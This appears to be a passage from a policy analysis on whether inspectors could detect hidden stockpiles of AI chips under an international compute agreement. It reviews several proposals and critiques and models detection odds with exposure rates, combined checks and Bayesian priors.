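Baker and colleagues say that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. It is hard to see how the hardware layers could do this for a hidden reserve, because inspectors can attach sensors only to chips they know about, and chips bought before an agreement may lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware layers until the technology improves substantially. Their working paper has not had formal peer review.

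Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But their main scheme relies on installing special hardware in data centres, so it too works best once inspectors know where the chips are.

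The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has addressed hidden chips more directly. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather most AI chips in monitored sites. The commentary considers this feasible, but calls it a significant challenge to be confident that no party is running a secret project with undeclared chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic and says a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. Both can be right, because a running training operation gives searchers more to find than stored chips do.

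Sceptics doubt that inspections would work at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control as precedents.

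They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible", since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any visible change in inventory. (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this claim.) The objection is serious for rules about how people use models, but much weaker against a count of chips, which does not depend on what the chips compute. If the charge that China would cheat is right, a hidden reserve is more likely to exist, but inspectors would not necessarily be any less likely to find it.

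An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse, which may be the more difficult objection for inspectors. More access gives inspectors more assurance but exposes more secrets, and measures to protect those secrets leave more uncertainty. Domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand still more access. UNSCOM had a similar problem in Iraq, where it could not easily separate inspection from spying. The chance of detection may therefore depend as much on what governments will tolerate as on technology.

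### An estimate with three exposure rates

If a reserve faces a constant yearly exposure rate h, its chance of staying hidden for t years is exp(−ht). The table uses three assumed rates. The middle one, 0.10, is a little below the rate of 0.116 for past weapons plants. The low rate might suit chips in storage with few insiders, and the high rate might suit a large cluster in use while several countries search for it.

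| Years hidden | Low rate (0.03) | Middle rate (0.10) | High rate (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 91% | 74% | 41% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 74% | 37% | 5% |

In practice, the risk of detection would change over time. Suppose a state faces the low rate while it stores its chips for three years, then the high rate while it runs them for a year. It would have a 91 per cent chance of starting to use them undetected and a 68 per cent chance of staying undetected for all four years.

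An exposure rate that looks high over a decade may be of little use against a project that takes months. Even at the high rate, others would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding a running project within 12 months, and a 13 per cent chance within 5.74 months, which is the time *Agreements Have a Clock* gives for a follower to catch up after two years of compliance.

The possibility that nobody acts raises the hider's chances further. If s is the chance of staying hidden and a is the chance that others respond effectively to a discovery, then

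chance of success = s + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

At the middle rate, the chance s that the reserve stays hidden for five years is 61 per cent. If others respond effectively to half of discoveries, the chance of success is 80 per cent. If they respond effectively to only a quarter, it is 90 per cent. A quarter is roughly the historical record, since others responded effectively to two of the eight weapons plants.

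### Several checks and their shared blind spots

Inspectors would not rely on one method. If each check has a chance d of finding the reserve, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − Π(1 − d)

The symbol Π means multiplying together each check's chance of failure, 1 − d. Six checks that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the reserve would together have an 88 per cent chance of finding it.

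But the checks may fail for the same reason. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on people who know the secret, so a small and loyal staff could defeat all of them. Suppose 30 per cent of hidden reserves are so well protected that no check can find them. The table keeps each check's average success rate across all reserves at 30 per cent, so each check finds about 43 per cent of the other reserves.

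| Number of checks | Fully independent | With a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 6 | 88% | 68% |
| 12 | 99% | 70% |

With the blind spot, going from six checks to twelve adds only about two percentage points, and no number of further checks could raise the total above 70 per cent. Adding a method that does not depend on insiders, such as comparing manufacturers' delivery records with the declaration, would be more useful.

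### What a clean search or an alarm would mean

As in the case of Iraq, what a search result means depends on how likely hiding seemed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the search result. The calculation below assumes a 20 per cent prior, a 70 per cent chance that a search detects a hidden reserve, and a 5 per cent chance that it raises a false alarm about an honest state.

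Among 1,000 such cases, 200 states would be hiding chips, and the search would catch 140 of them and miss 60. The other 800 states would be honest, and the search would clear 760 and raise false alarms for 40. So 60 of the 820 states with a clean result would be hiding chips, or about 7 per cent. Of the 180 states that set off an alarm, 140 would be hiding chips, or 78 per cent. The next table changes only the prior.

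| Chance of hiding before the search | After a clean search | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 20% | 7% | 78% |
| 90% | 74% | 99% |

The prior has the largest effect on the results. With a prior of 20 per cent, raising the detection rate from 20 to 90 per cent would lower the chance of hiding after a clean search from 17 to 3 per cent. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 20 per cent would lower the chance after an alarm from 95 to 47 per cent. Both ranges are narrower than those in the table. The prior also has the least evidence behind it, since it depends on a judgement about a government's intentions. Someone who agreed with Dodge and Hochberg might start at 90 per cent and still think after a clean search that China was probably cheating, while someone who started at 2 per cent would regard most alarms as false.

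A second search would help only if it could find what the first one missed. With a 20 per cent prior, two independent searches that found nothing would reduce the chance of hiding to about 2 per cent, but a second search with the same blind spot as the first would barely lower it further. Similarly, with a 2 per cent prior, a second alarm from an unrelated source would raise the chance from 22 to 80 per cent, but two reports from the same informer should count as one.
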